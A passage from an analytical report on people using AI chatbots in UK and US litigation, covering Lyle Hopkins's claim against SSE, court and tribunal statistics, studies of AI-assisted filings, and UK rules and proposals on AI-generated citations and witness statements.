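The higher figures overstate his gain, because the payment includes costs he had already paid. If those included £155 in court fees, he gained £2,023.88, or £20.24 an hour over 100 hours and £6.75 over 300. It is also doubtful that the full £1,091 should count, because he might never have had to pay it. If SSE had only a 50% chance of eventually collecting the debt, cancelling it was worth £545.50 to him, and he earned £16.33 an hour over 100 hours before deducting the fees.

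The hours probably include phone calls and complaints he made before the court claim, and using AI for the claim could not have recovered that time. Nobody knows how long the rest would have taken without AI. If AI cut the total from 200 hours to 100, it doubled his return from £10.89 an hour, which is below the minimum wage, to £21.79, which is well above it. On a claim of this size, the time saved could be worth more than any improvement in the chance of winning.

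None of these figures includes the effect on his doctorate, which he was due to finish in October but has had to extend. He is asking donors to help with his living costs. A couple of extra months in Oxford could easily cost more than he gained.

### Other people who won with AI

In three other cases from 2026, people who used AI also won, but they used different tools and had different amounts of human help.

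| Person | AI tool | Legal help from people | At stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyle Hopkins | ChatGPT and Claude | None reported | £1,091 demand and a claim for compensation | Debt declared not owed; £1,087.88 to be paid |
| Tamires Camal Taquidir | Garfield AI | Barrister at the trial | £7,000 in unpaid fees | Full sum awarded |
| Linda Foster and Richard Hitchens | Paid legal research tool | None; they could not afford it | Possession of their home | Possession order overturned on appeal |
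| "David", a London tenant | Unnamed AI model | None reported | Rent rise of £17.92 a month | Rent cut by roughly £210 a month |

Camal Taquidir's case reached trial in May 2026, according to Foot Anstey's *Garfield AI's first court victory*. Garfield had drafted her claim and her answer to a counterclaim, written four witness statements and prepared the bundle. She then decided not to represent herself and chose a junior barrister, Dominic Li, from a list Young had obtained. The other side also had a barrister, according to The Pioneer's *AI-Powered law firm wins court case against human lawyers in UK first* (2026).

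Li told Legal Futures that the case depended on whether there was an oral agreement and on its terms. When two people remember a conversation differently, the judge has to decide whom to believe, so questioning the witnesses matters a great deal. Li called the advocacy "essential and a fundamentally human exercise". Hopkins's case was quite different, and he could argue it himself partly because so much of it was already in writing.

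Young said that users had started more than 600 claims through Garfield and it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. That averages about £830 per claim started, if both figures are close to the true totals. The average is not a measure of how many users won, because a few large claims could account for much of the money.

Foster and Hitchens, tenants in their seventies, stopped using underfloor heating they thought was unsafe and stopped paying their electricity charge. Their landlord, Wargrave on Thames Housing Association, said the charge also covered electricity for communal areas and went to court for possession of their flat. The tenants lost at trial. Inside Housing's *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order* reports that, on appeal, Mr Justice Sweeting decided the charge did not cover communal electricity.

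They paid £124 a month for a year, £1,488 in total, for a specialist AI tool to find authorities, research the law and prepare their submissions. They borrowed the money from Hitchens's brother, according to *AI and Legal Costs* (Lee, 2026). In a separate ruling on costs on 19 November, Sweeting made the housing association repay the money. He found that the subscription had made "a real contribution to the proper presentation" of their case, according to *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool* (Rose, 2026).

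The housing association argued that the subscription was an overhead, like a lawyer's office costs. Sweeting treated it as a disbursement, an expense paid for a particular case, and applied the usual test of whether it was reasonable and proportionate. He thought it would be odd if lawyers could use AI in litigation while people without lawyers were in effect unable to. He also took into account that the appeal was mainly about law, that the tenants could have lost their home, and that they had bought the tool specifically for the case. He warned that other litigants would not automatically get their money back.

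He allowed the tenants the full cost of the software but, Lee reports, substantially reduced their claim for the time they had spent on the case. Hopkins could not have relied on the ruling even if it had come earlier, because the costs that a winner can recover on the small claims track do not include software. A £1,488 subscription would also have cost more than SSE has to pay him.

The tenants lost at trial and then won an appeal that they had prepared with AI, but this does not by itself show that AI changed the result. The appeal went to a different judge and concerned the meaning of a few words in a tenancy agreement. If the trial judge had misread those words, a good argument written without AI might have succeeded too. Sweeting credited the tool with helping the tenants present their case properly but did not find that they would have lost without it.

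David, the London tenant, looked up similar flats on the property website Zoopla and had an AI model draft papers arguing that his rent rise was out of line with the area. Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*, relays his story from the news site London Centric. The tribunal rejected the increase and cut his existing rent by about $279 a month (roughly £210 at Wilkins's exchange rate, or £2,500 a year).

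That is a striking result for a £47 application, but other tenants do well too. *Landlords secure full rent increases in just 28% of cases* (Loc, 2026) reports an analysis of 74 tribunal decisions in September 2026. Landlords got the full increase in 21 of them (28.4%), so tenants in the other 53 got at least some reduction in the proposed rent. David's comparison with nearby flats was the kind of evidence the tribunal needed, and he found the flats himself, so AI may have done more to get him to apply than to win the case.

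### Why reported wins overstate the success rate

Published cases are skewed towards wins, because beating a large company with a chatbot makes a good story for a journalist, while people who lose a £500 claim usually don't tell anyone. TechRadar's *I did it all with the help of AI* describes one of these wins, by a driver who used ChatGPT in a three-year parking dispute.

Suppose 1,000 people bring claims with AI and 400 of them win. If news outlets cover one winner in 20 and one loser in 200, readers see 20 wins and three losses. The success rate appears to be 87% when it is 40%.

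Online forums have a similar problem because people choose what to post. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examines Reddit posts by people who used AI legal advice in real disputes. Those posts can show how people check the advice, but not how often it works.

Law firms that act for defendants have a reason to publicise cases that AI-assisted claimants lose. Laight and Laver, for example, wrote about a claim that a court struck out after an insurer had supported the defence. Published wins and losses can't be used to estimate how often AI-assisted claims succeed, because nobody knows what share of either becomes public.

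Even an accurate success rate would not measure how much AI helped. People who keep their emails are more likely to win and may also be more likely to use AI well. Most people without a lawyer use general chatbots because the more sophisticated legal tools are still largely restricted to professionals, as *Credible, Not Always Correct* points out. So the successes of Garfield's client and the Wargrave tenants are a poor guide to how much ChatGPT would help someone else.

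### What controlled studies of legal help have found

A randomised trial avoids these problems by using chance to decide who gets help. The two groups then start with roughly equally good cases, so a large enough difference in their results must come from the help. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, cites two American trials as reasons to doubt that limited legal help reliably changes outcomes. Both predate ChatGPT by years, but they tested a kind of help that people now hope to get from AI.

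In the earlier trial, published in 2012, Greiner and Pattanayak studied around 200 people in Massachusetts with disputes over unemployment benefit. Harvard law students offered to represent a randomly chosen group of them. The offer delayed the decisions and made no clear difference to who won. One likely reason is that the hearings were informal and the judges asked many of the questions themselves. Small claims hearings can work the same way, so not having a lawyer may have hurt Hopkins less than it would have in other courts. But a trial of this size could easily miss a modest effect.

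In 2013, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy reported a different result in a trial of 129 tenants facing eviction. All the tenants could get coaching and help with their court forms, and a random group was also offered a lawyer to handle the whole case. About two-thirds of those offered a lawyer kept their homes, compared with a little over a third of the others. Coaching and help with forms is close to what a chatbot provides, and in this trial it was clearly worse than a lawyer. But the same researchers found no clear difference in a similar trial in another Massachusetts court, so the value of a lawyer seems to depend on the court and the kind of case.

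AI seems most likely to help with drafting, since a model can write in the style of a lawyer. But a better document does not necessarily lead to a better result, particularly in a small claim, where the judge can ask about anything the claimant has explained badly.

Cohen-Sasson's own study is the largest attempt to find out what happens to AI-assisted cases, although it is not an experiment. It examined 12,842 complaints, the documents that start a case, filed by people without lawyers in US federal courts between 2018 and 2025. All were civil rights or other statutory claims. Cohen-Sasson could not ask the litigants whether they had used AI, so the study scored each complaint on three features of its writing. It used complaints filed before ChatGPT's release to set the threshold for inferring AI use.

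Among complaints written after ChatGPT came out and not on a standard court form, those that appeared to be AI-written cited more authorities. They did not win more often, and courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. They also tended to end at an earlier stage.

This does not mean that AI made those cases worse. It may have helped people with hopeless claims, who would otherwise have given up, to write something that looked like a proper complaint. Those claims would lower the average even if AI had improved every case it was used in. The scoring will also have put some complaints in the wrong group, and federal civil rights cases are much harder for a lay person than an argument about an electricity meter. The study does show that polished documents full of citations are not enough to win.

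*From Process to Evidence* (2026) found no research on whether people representing themselves can assess the quality of AI-generated legal writing. Hopkins was unusually well prepared to do this, at least on the technical side.

A proper trial in the English small claims track would give a random half of claimants a good AI tool when they start their claims. It would record how many gave up or settled as well as how many won, since the main benefit may be that fewer people give up. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% would take about 3,100 claimants at the usual statistical standards. Many claimants in the other half would use a free chatbot anyway, so the trial would compare a good tool with whatever people can already get on their phones.

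## Whether AI is bringing more claims to court

According to Rose, Hopkins argued that the justice system needs to digitise properly because many more people will try to do what he did. The county court is receiving more claims than before, but it is much less clear that AI is the reason.

### Why cheaper drafting could mean more claims

People are more likely to sue when they expect the gain to outweigh the money and effort a claim takes. Suppose someone has a 60% chance of winning a £400 dispute, with court fees of £109 that the loser pays. If preparing the case takes 20 hours and the claimant values their time at £10 an hour, they can expect to end up about £4 worse off. If a chatbot cuts the work to five hours, they can expect to end up about £146 better off, which makes the claim worth bringing.

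The hearing takes as much of the judge's time as before. The defendant still has to find out what happened and write a defence. If AI makes the claimant's documents longer, both the judge and the defendant have more to read. The claimant may also save less time than the example assumes, since Hopkins estimates that he spent at least a hundred hours on his dispute even with AI.

Even a company that wins usually has to pay its own lawyer. At £201 an hour, three hours spent answering the £400 claim would cost £603, so it would be cheaper to pay the claimant, even if the claim was weak.

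### What judges expect

In a speech on 4 February 2026, Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and most senior civil judge in England and Wales, said that "almost every individual litigant in person and small business" now turns to AI first. He expected many more civil claims because AI can create them free of charge. *How AI is reshaping the legal system* (2026), a summary of the speech by the law firm CMS, gives no survey or count to support his statement about litigants, which is best treated as his impression.

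In his speech *AI and Civil Justice*, given in Oxford in May, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Briggs (2026) told his audience to prepare for a "tsunami". According to Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system*, he expects a surge of small and moderate claims from people without lawyers, because a user with reasonable computer skills can now turn a rambling account of a dispute into a passable claim. He made this prediction two months before Hopkins's hearing.

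For *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), the charity JUSTICE and its research partner surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16%) had used a chatbot to discuss it. Only 6% of the chatbot users had relied on AI alone.

The survey suggests that most people with a legal problem had not yet asked a chatbot about it. Vos could still be right, because most disputes never reach a court and people who sue may be much more likely to use AI.

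### What the county court figures show

The latest official figures cover April to June 2026. The table compares them with the same three months of 2025, using reports by Legal Futures and the Law Society Gazette. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentage changes.

| County court | April to June 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All new claims | 513,780 | 571,250 |
| Claims under £500 | about 202,000 | 245,000 |
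| Claims defended | about 71,000 | 82,000 |
| Trials | about 13,000 | 12,000 |
| Median wait for a small claims trial | 40.3 weeks | 41 weeks |

The 571,250 new claims were the most in any quarter since the Ministry of Justice began publishing quarterly figures in 2009. Courts allocate a claim to the small claims track only after someone defends it, so the number of claims under £500 is the closest guide here to how many new small claims there are. Claims under £500 rose by about 43,000, roughly three-quarters of the total increase.

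The ministry said the rise in money and damages claims was probably due to claims over parking on private land, although it looks like what Vos and Briggs predicted. The claimants in parking cases are typically parking companies, which had standard forms and automated systems long before ChatGPT. In most of these cases, the driver is the defendant and the one who might ask a chatbot for help.

If AI were helping many more defendants respond, the share of claims that people defend should rise. It rose from about 13.9% to 14.4%, a small change that could easily have other causes.

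JUSTICE notes that county court claims rose by 30% between the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the end of 2025. The charity says this is only a correlation. The rise also started from a low point, and the courts were still recovering from the pandemic. JUSTICE counts 415,807 claims in the last quarter of 2025, while the Ministry of Justice's *Civil Justice Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives 454,000, so the charity may have left out some types of claim.

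Users of Garfield AI, a specialist AI service, had started only about 600 claims in just over a year, while the county court received about two million in the year to June 2026. Any large effect of AI on the number of claims would have to come from ordinary chatbots, and court statistics don't record who used one.

Waiting times don't show a clear change either. The median wait for a small claims trial was 36.1 weeks at the end of 2025, according to the Law Society Gazette, and 37.6 weeks in early 2026, according to Legal Futures' *County court delays continue to fall, figures show* (2026). It then rose to 41 weeks, but the wait in spring 2025 had been almost as long. The Gazette suggested that the earlier improvement might be partly due to a shift towards simpler money claims.

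Monthly figures from HMCTS (2026), the agency that runs the courts, support the same conclusion. The average time from receiving a small claim to its first full hearing was 48.6 weeks in July 2025 and 47.4 weeks in July 2026, and stayed between 46 and just over 50 weeks in the months between.

Mediation may have absorbed some of the extra cases, since a claim settled over the telephone doesn't need a judge. Mediators handled 10,001 small claims in July 2026, up from 5,339 a year earlier, and settled 2,663 of them, up from 1,585. The share that settled fell from 29.7% to 26.6%.

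### Tribunals have longer queues

Tribunals are a better place than the county court to look for an effect of AI on the number of claims, because parking companies do not bring claims in tribunals. New employment tribunal claims rose by 28% while completed cases fell by 6%, according to *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (Young, 2026).

The monthly figures from HMCTS show how different the tribunals are from one another.

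| Tribunal | New cases, July 2025 | New cases, July 2026 | Open cases, July 2025 | Open cases, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 4,350 | 5,262 | 50,495 | 79,336 |
| Social security and child support | 12,208 | 16,520 | 81,014 | 133,373 |
| Immigration and asylum | 11,247 | 6,178 | 112,163 | 154,571 |

AI could have contributed to the first two rises, since a worker or benefit claimant can use a chatbot as easily as Hopkins did. But new immigration cases fell by 45% over the same year, when chatbots were just as available. Government decisions, changes in the law and the economy also affect how many people go to a tribunal. A backlog can also grow without a rise in new cases if the tribunal completes fewer cases than it receives. Employment tribunals completed 2,827 cases in July 2026, little more than half the number they received.

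None of these figures separates AI-written claims from the rest.

### The American study

The best evidence that AI is bringing people to court comes from the United States. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases in the federal courts. They excluded mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one faulty product, and cases filed by prisoners.

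From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers brought about 11% of cases. The share was 11.4% in the year to September 2023, then 14.5% and 16.8% in the next two years. The number of cases brought without lawyers rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while the number brought with lawyers stayed roughly level.

Shah and Levy then looked for signs that AI was responsible:

- **Who was suing.** Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer roughly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. Cases in which only the defendant had none fell from 4,650 to 3,896. A plaintiff chooses whether to start a case, so cheaper drafting should affect plaintiffs more.
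- **What they were suing about.** The rise came almost entirely in types of case that people often brought without a lawyer before AI, such as civil rights and employment discrimination. The share barely moved in fields such as patents, where a case needs much more than a well-written complaint.
- **Where they were.** In all but six states, 2025 had more of these cases than any year from 2005 to 2022. A change in one court's rules could not explain that.

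They also ran Pangram, an AI-detection tool, on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% of those from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

The sample included complaints written by lawyers, and the archive it came from contains too few complaints by people without lawyers. So although the sample shows that AI text has become common in federal complaints, it can't show that AI users filed the additional cases.

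Shah and Levy argue in their introduction that the pattern is hard to explain without AI, but write that they do not claim to have identified a causal effect. Their conclusion is less careful and calls the increase "technology-driven".

### Georgetown's objections

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that Shah and Levy draw stronger conclusions than their data support. They do not appear to have replied publicly, but they had already answered some of the criticism in their paper.

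One objection is to the software, Pangram, a commercial product whose workings are secret. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not use legal documents. Other research has found that AI detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers and miss paraphrased AI text.

The 800 older complaints did test the software on legal documents, though, and it made only one mistake. If the software misses paraphrased text, the true share of AI-written complaints is higher than 18%. The more serious weakness is that finding AI text in complaints doesn't show that AI caused more people to sue.

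A stronger objection is that economic hardship, rather than AI, may explain the increase. American household debt had reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who are short of money are more likely to end up in court and less able to pay a lawyer. Georgetown Law also points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT. It interprets the paper's data as showing that the share without lawyers rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis, while Shah and Levy describe the same period as stable.

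Debt alone doesn't explain the recent rise very well. People who fall behind on a credit card are usually defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The share of cases without lawyers also didn't change until after September 2023, even though total filings had been growing for two years. But hardship can make people plaintiffs too, for example when they lose a job and believe the employer discriminated against them.

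Georgetown Law's third explanation is that people may have been left to sue for themselves after the Trump administration cut back the federal agencies that enforce consumer and civil rights law. That could explain part of the jump in 2025, but more than half of the rise in the share had happened by September 2024, before the administration took office.

AI probably brought some additional people to the federal courts, but the study can't establish how many, and its results may not apply to the Oxford case. A federal case costs $405 to file and has strict rules on what a complaint must contain, so Shah and Levy expect a larger effect in simpler local courts. An English small claim is simpler still, but the process was already designed for people without lawyers, so AI may have removed less of an obstacle.

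### Unmet need or a burden

If AI is bringing more people to court, they may have had good claims that they couldn't pursue before. JUSTICE found that people often asked chatbots about housing, debt, employment and consumer problems, most of which legal aid doesn't cover. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary in England and Wales, has commented favourably on the quality of these litigants' work.

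Opposing lawyers often see it differently. The owner of a family law firm told the Law Society Gazette that hallucinations were "becoming a nightmare" because an opponent's false citations took so long to check. Kennedys' *The AI-assisted litigant in person* similarly complains about the cost of responding to badly drafted claims. Kennedys acts for defendants, so it mostly sees these claims from the side that has to pay to answer them.

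The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* describes one of the worst cases. An American called Sauve used ChatGPT and Claude to bring back a case that a judge had already dismissed. He added 50 filings, and court staff had to read and record every one. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling and called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts".

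Shah and Levy found that cases brought without a lawyer did not take longer to finish, but the average one produced 23.3 entries in the court's record in its first six months, up from 16.9. Lawyers also produced more entries per case, up from 18.2 to 22.5. In total, cases without lawyers generated more than two and a half times as many entries per court as before AI.

Outcomes changed less than one might expect if the new claims were hopeless. Among cases that ended within six months, judges dismissed about 63%, compared with 60% before AI, and 23% settled, compared with 20%. Because the number of cases roughly doubled, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500.

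Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written failed more often than others, and concluded that AI's benefits are uneven. In Britain, JUSTICE found that chatbot users were more likely to be young, male and employed, so people who struggle to get legal help for other reasons may benefit least. But among complaints that looked AI-written, Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *Artificial Access to Justice*, found a modest rise in those from people with women's names, so the pattern may differ between countries.

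### What data would settle it

Researchers in Britain have hardly begun to measure any of this. In the July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation, Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in use or in development across the justice system. Only seven had any public evaluation data, according to *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* (Jones, 2026). Twelve of the tools help run courts and tribunals, for example by transcribing hearings or scheduling cases.

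Evidence that a tool saves staff time is useful when courts have long queues, but the same tool could still leave a tenant confused about a court order. Sargeant also points out that many legal problems never enter official records, because the person gives up or doesn't realise that the law could help.

She looked at more than 3,800 questions that people asked a legal tool based on GPT-4, and found that 70% gave no facts about the person's situation. A claim that starts from such a question is more likely to become the kind Kennedys complains about.

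To tell whether AI is bringing good claims or bad ones to the county court, researchers would first need to count claims by individuals without lawyers separately from those by parking companies and other bulk users. They would also need to know which claimants had used AI. A question on the claim form would be a simple way to find out, although some people would not answer honestly.

The outcomes of claims matter as much as their number, and a falling success rate can be misleading. Suppose 10,000 people sue each year and half of them win. If AI raises the number to 15,000 and the success rate drops to 45%, there are 6,750 winners instead of 5,000, so 1,750 more people receive what they were owed. There are also 3,250 more failed claims, each of which takes up a defendant's time and perhaps means paying a lawyer.

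Whether that is a good trade depends on how much work the failed claims cause. It probably is if a judge can reject most of them on paper in ten minutes, but if each needs a three-hour hearing, people with good claims will have to wait longer. To find out, the courts would need to record how much of a judge's time each claim takes, as well as how it ends. A regular survey of people who had a legal problem but did not sue would show whether AI was reducing unmet need or mainly helping people who would have sued anyway.

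### How far the courts have gone digital

Hopkins's call for proper digitisation is partly out of date. People can already start a money claim online. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Future Visions of Justice*, the Deputy Head of Civil Justice said that a "Digital Justice System already exists to a significant extent". He did not think it needed a huge new IT project, though he also quoted the novelist William Gibson's remark that the future is already here but unevenly distributed.

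The move to digital court services is uneven. In July 2026, people made 96% of divorce applications and 82% of probate applications digitally, according to HMCTS, which gives no equivalent figure for civil claims. The first pilots under the new Online Procedure Rules began only at the end of September 2026. Hilborne (2026) reports in *First pilots under Online Procedure Rules go live* that they cover digital claims for possession of property in just three county courts. They do not cover billing disputes like Hopkins's.

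Judges have also had access to an AI tool, Microsoft's Copilot Chat, since April 2025. Sargeant describes a tax tribunal judge who used it to summarise the parties' documents and made all the decisions himself. In a small claim with a 100-page bundle, a summary could save some reading time, though the judge would still need to check it against the bundle.

Vos also wants to help people before they sue. He described online services that would give reliable legal information and direct disputes to mediation or an ombudsman, with AI suggesting solutions. CMS suggests such a system could also help claimants spot invented cases before relying on them. Hopkins had already been to the ombudsman, and SSE still sent debt collectors, so better advice at that stage would not have been enough for him.

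Online forms and digital bundles would save court staff a lot of sorting and copying. But they would also make it even easier to sue, and a judge would still need to decide each contested claim. The rule committee's proposal to let judges decide more small claims on paper without the parties' consent would save more of judges' time, but someone like Hopkins could lose the chance to answer a company's barrister in person.

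## What courts require of people who use AI without a lawyer

Hopkins did not have to tell the court that he had used AI. When his case came up in July 2026, the civil courts of England and Wales had no general rule requiring anyone to disclose it.

The judge could still have asked Hopkins whether he used AI. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) says that if a chatbot seems to have written a litigant's documents, judges can ask whether the litigant used one and what checks they made. Judges can also tell litigants that they are responsible for what they put before the court. Neither press report mentions whether the judge asked Hopkins.

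The guidance lists signs of AI use for judges to look for, including unfamiliar cases, American spelling, and text that seems persuasive until the judge reads it closely. The most obvious sign is a leftover phrase such as "as an AI language model, I can't". Careful checking will remove most of these signs, so judges are most likely to question the people who checked least.

A litigant is responsible for false content even if a chatbot wrote it. Telling the judge that ChatGPT supplied a case may explain the mistake, but the litigant still has to withdraw the citation. According to the guidance, a chatbot may be the only help some people get, and they rarely have the skills to check its legal answers.

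### What a statement of truth means

Claim forms and formal witness statements end with a statement of truth, in which the person signing states that they believe the facts in the document are true. Since 2020 the standard wording has included a warning that anyone who makes a false statement without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court. Those proceedings can end in a fine or prison.

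Suppose a chatbot writes "The claimant telephoned SSE on 12 March 2025", but the claimant sent an email that day. If the claimant reads the sentence and signs because they misremember, they have made an honest mistake, which they should correct. If they notice the error and sign anyway, they have lied to the court. Signing without reading the draft also leaves them in a weak position, because it is hard for them to claim an honest belief in a sentence they have never seen.

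A skeleton argument does not normally need a statement of truth because it contains legal argument, not evidence. But knowingly citing an invented case in one can still be contempt of court.

### What lawyers face for the same mistake

A lawyer who files false material may also have broken professional rules, which a regulator can enforce. The leading decision is Ayinde v Haringey, in which a man called Ayinde took a London council to court. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the council's solicitors found that five of the cases his barrister had cited did not seem to exist. The barrister wrote back that the citation errors could be "easily explained" and criticised the solicitors for focusing on them, but did not explain them.

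The court made a wasted costs order. Prospect's *The use of artificial intelligence in courts* (2025) explains that civil courts can make these orders against lawyers personally. The lawyers were also referred to their regulators, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI in the Courtroom*.

In its June 2025 judgment in Ayinde, the High Court said that a court can publicly criticise a lawyer who breaks these duties, order them to pay costs, strike out the case, refer them to a regulator or the police, or start contempt proceedings. It thought public criticism alone would rarely be enough. But it held that carelessness is not contempt, which requires the person to know that the material is false or to lack an honest belief that it is true.

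In April 2026, a county court judge applied *Ayinde* in *Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop*, a small claim about the return of goods. Grimshaw (2026) describes three documents that the claimant's solicitors had filed for her appeal. The documents cited one case for two different points, but the reference belonged to a family case that supported neither. They also included comments that an AI tool seemed to have written for the lawyers, such as "your client was a litigant in person", and in one place had "[ref]" instead of a page number.

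The solicitor in charge said that a paralegal had used electronic research tools, including some in the firm's case management software. The solicitor had reviewed the documents but not checked the citations. Grimshaw found a reckless disregard for accuracy, and he thought this criticism was more justified because the solicitor had signed a statement of truth on one of the documents. He found no deliberate attempt to mislead, so he did not start contempt proceedings. He referred both the solicitor and the firm's director to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and ordered publication of the judgment.

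Other county court judges have taken a similar view. Legal Futures' *Law firm that cited fake AI-generated cases to pay wasted costs* reports that Judge Charman found a solicitor and his firm had behaved improperly, unreasonably and negligently.

Grimshaw wrote that a court is entitled to expect any party to cite authorities accurately, particularly a party with a lawyer. Hopkins therefore had to meet the same basic standard. But he had no regulator and no professional licence to lose, and he could not face a wasted costs order, which a court can make only against representatives.

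### What happens to litigants who cite false cases

Courts have generally been more lenient with litigants in person than with lawyers, at least in the cases that have attracted attention. Greenberg Traurig explains that some litigants cannot be expected to know that a case is false or how to look it up.

In 2026 a former restaurateur called Rafique appealed against HMRC's decision to hold him personally liable for VAT. City AM's *Tax judge criticises 'fabricated AI cases' cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that AI had written several of his messages and skeleton arguments and he had not checked them. The documents cited invented cases, as well as real cases that did not support the points being made. He lost but avoided contempt proceedings. The judge said he understood why a litigant without a lawyer might think AI could help.

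Contempt is also difficult to establish because it requires proof of what someone knew. In Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet, a 2025 High Court case, two litigants in person relied on a summary of a judgment that did not exist. The judge decided, with some reluctance, not to start contempt proceedings because he doubted that a court could be sure they had known the summary was fake.

An application written with AI can also fail without any finding of misconduct. The Law Society Gazette reported on an employment tribunal claimant, known as CX, who had won £53,782.86 for discrimination and harassment and asked the tribunal to reconsider the remedy. The judge refused because the request had no reasonable prospect of success. She also said that the documents, which AI had apparently written, would have been easier to understand in CX's own words.

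Hopkins would have had less of an excuse than most, because he already knew that ChatGPT invented things.

The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a list of false citations in UK courts and tribunals, which reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally puts 64% of them in a category for litigants in person, which includes lawyers representing themselves and companies without lawyers. Another 18% involve lawyers or law firm teams, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The county court handles far more cases than the tribunals that dominate the list but accounts for only 5% of entries, probably in large part because few of its judgments are published. Some entries are only suspected or disputed cases of AI use, and Lee warns that the figures don't show which group makes more mistakes.

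Costs are a more realistic threat to a litigant in person than contempt. Outside the small claims track, false citations can increase the legal costs the loser has to pay. In Taiwo v Homelets of Bath, the High Court found that a "bogus" authority and repeated, undisciplined applications had added to the burden on the court and the other side (Local Government Lawyer, 2026).

*UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation* (So, 2026) reports that Robert Buckland, a former lord chancellor, wants judges to use costs orders more. He argues that AI has changed the economics of litigation.

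The small claims rules make it harder to recover the cost of dealing with invented cases. Suppose SSE's solicitor had spent three hours, at £201 an hour, looking for cases that Hopkins's chatbot had invented. Under the Orton decision, SSE could recover that £603 only by proving that Hopkins's conduct had no reasonable explanation. Someone who did not know that chatbots invent cases might have a reasonable explanation the first time. They would struggle to explain why they kept relying on a case after SSE wrote to say it did not exist.

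### What the Civil Justice Council proposed in October 2026

The Civil Justice Council decided in January 2025 to set up a working group on AI. According to the Council's page *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, the group was to consider whether legal representatives needed rules for using AI to prepare court documents. The group published an interim report in February 2026 and its final report on 29 October. Its chair, Sir Colin Birss, became Master of the Rolls three days later.

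The final report makes 15 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use in court documents* (2026). The central one is a new practice direction. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026) reports that it would bring together the existing rules on lawyers' responsibility to check AI output and explain the penalties for misuse. It would also cover specific uses of AI, such as preparing witness statements.

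Lawyers would not have to declare using AI for a skeleton argument or a statement of case, because a named lawyer already takes professional responsibility for the document. A statement of case is a document, such as a claim or defence, that sets out one side's position. According to the Law Society Gazette, the interim report had suggested a specific declaration for skeleton arguments as an alternative, but the final report did not adopt it. The working group also rejected requiring lawyers to name the tools they use. It did not recommend making parties ask for permission to use AI, according to Carolino (2026) in *Report addresses AI use to prepare documents in UK civil proceedings*.

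It was stricter about evidence. A witness of fact, someone who gives evidence about what happened, would have to declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substantive content of their statement. The aim is to keep the evidence in the witness's own words. The declaration would concern AI's effect on the statement, so it would not ban any particular tool. Expert witnesses could use AI to produce substantive content, but would have to disclose this in enough detail for the court and the other side to test their evidence.

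A criminal case shows why judges worry about witnesses using AI. Legal Futures' *Civil and criminal courts put focus on witnesses' use of AI* (2026) describes a rape trial at Lewes Crown Court that the judge stopped partway through. The only prosecution witness had a summary of what they remembered on their phone, followed by cross-examination questions with suggested answers. The prosecution challenged the judge's decision in the Court of Appeal. It is safer for a litigant to use a chatbot to practise questions for the other side's witness than to ask it to suggest answers for their own evidence.

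Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports that lawyers are unsure what "influenced" covers and that even routine preparation could count. Correcting the spelling of "recieved" clearly doesn't change the evidence. But if a witness who never counted writes "I emailed them loads of times" and a model changes this to "I notified the supplier on eleven occasions", the model has added a fact. It is harder to judge a case where a model finds a forgotten email in a folder, prompting the witness to mention it. The email is genuine, but the witness might not have included it without AI.

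The working group left litigants in person for later because they were outside its remit. Its interim report called regulating them "a particularly difficult challenge", according to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*. No regulator oversees how they conduct a case, and strict rules might discourage them from using a tool that helps them get justice. The final report recommends that the council and the Civil Procedure Rule Committee consider guidance for litigants in person "as a matter of urgency". In May, the Law Society had already asked the courts service and the solicitors' regulator for guidance on AI in court, according to Solicitor News' *Law Society calls for clear rules on AI use in court* (2026).

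These are all recommendations, and the new declarations will apply only if they are added to the rules. Statements of truth, the law of contempt, the courts' powers over costs and lawyers' professional duties already apply. The guidance for judges is also in use, but it does not impose rules on the parties.

### Which of Hopkins's documents would need a declaration

Under the current proposals, probably none of the documents Hopkins described to the press would need one. The table also includes a witness statement, although neither press report mentions that he wrote one.

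| Document | Rule in July 2026 | Proposed AI declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Claim form | Statement of truth | None from a lawyer; undecided for litigants in person |
| Main bundle | No AI rule | None for sorting and numbering |
| Skeleton argument | No AI rule | None from a lawyer; undecided for litigants in person |
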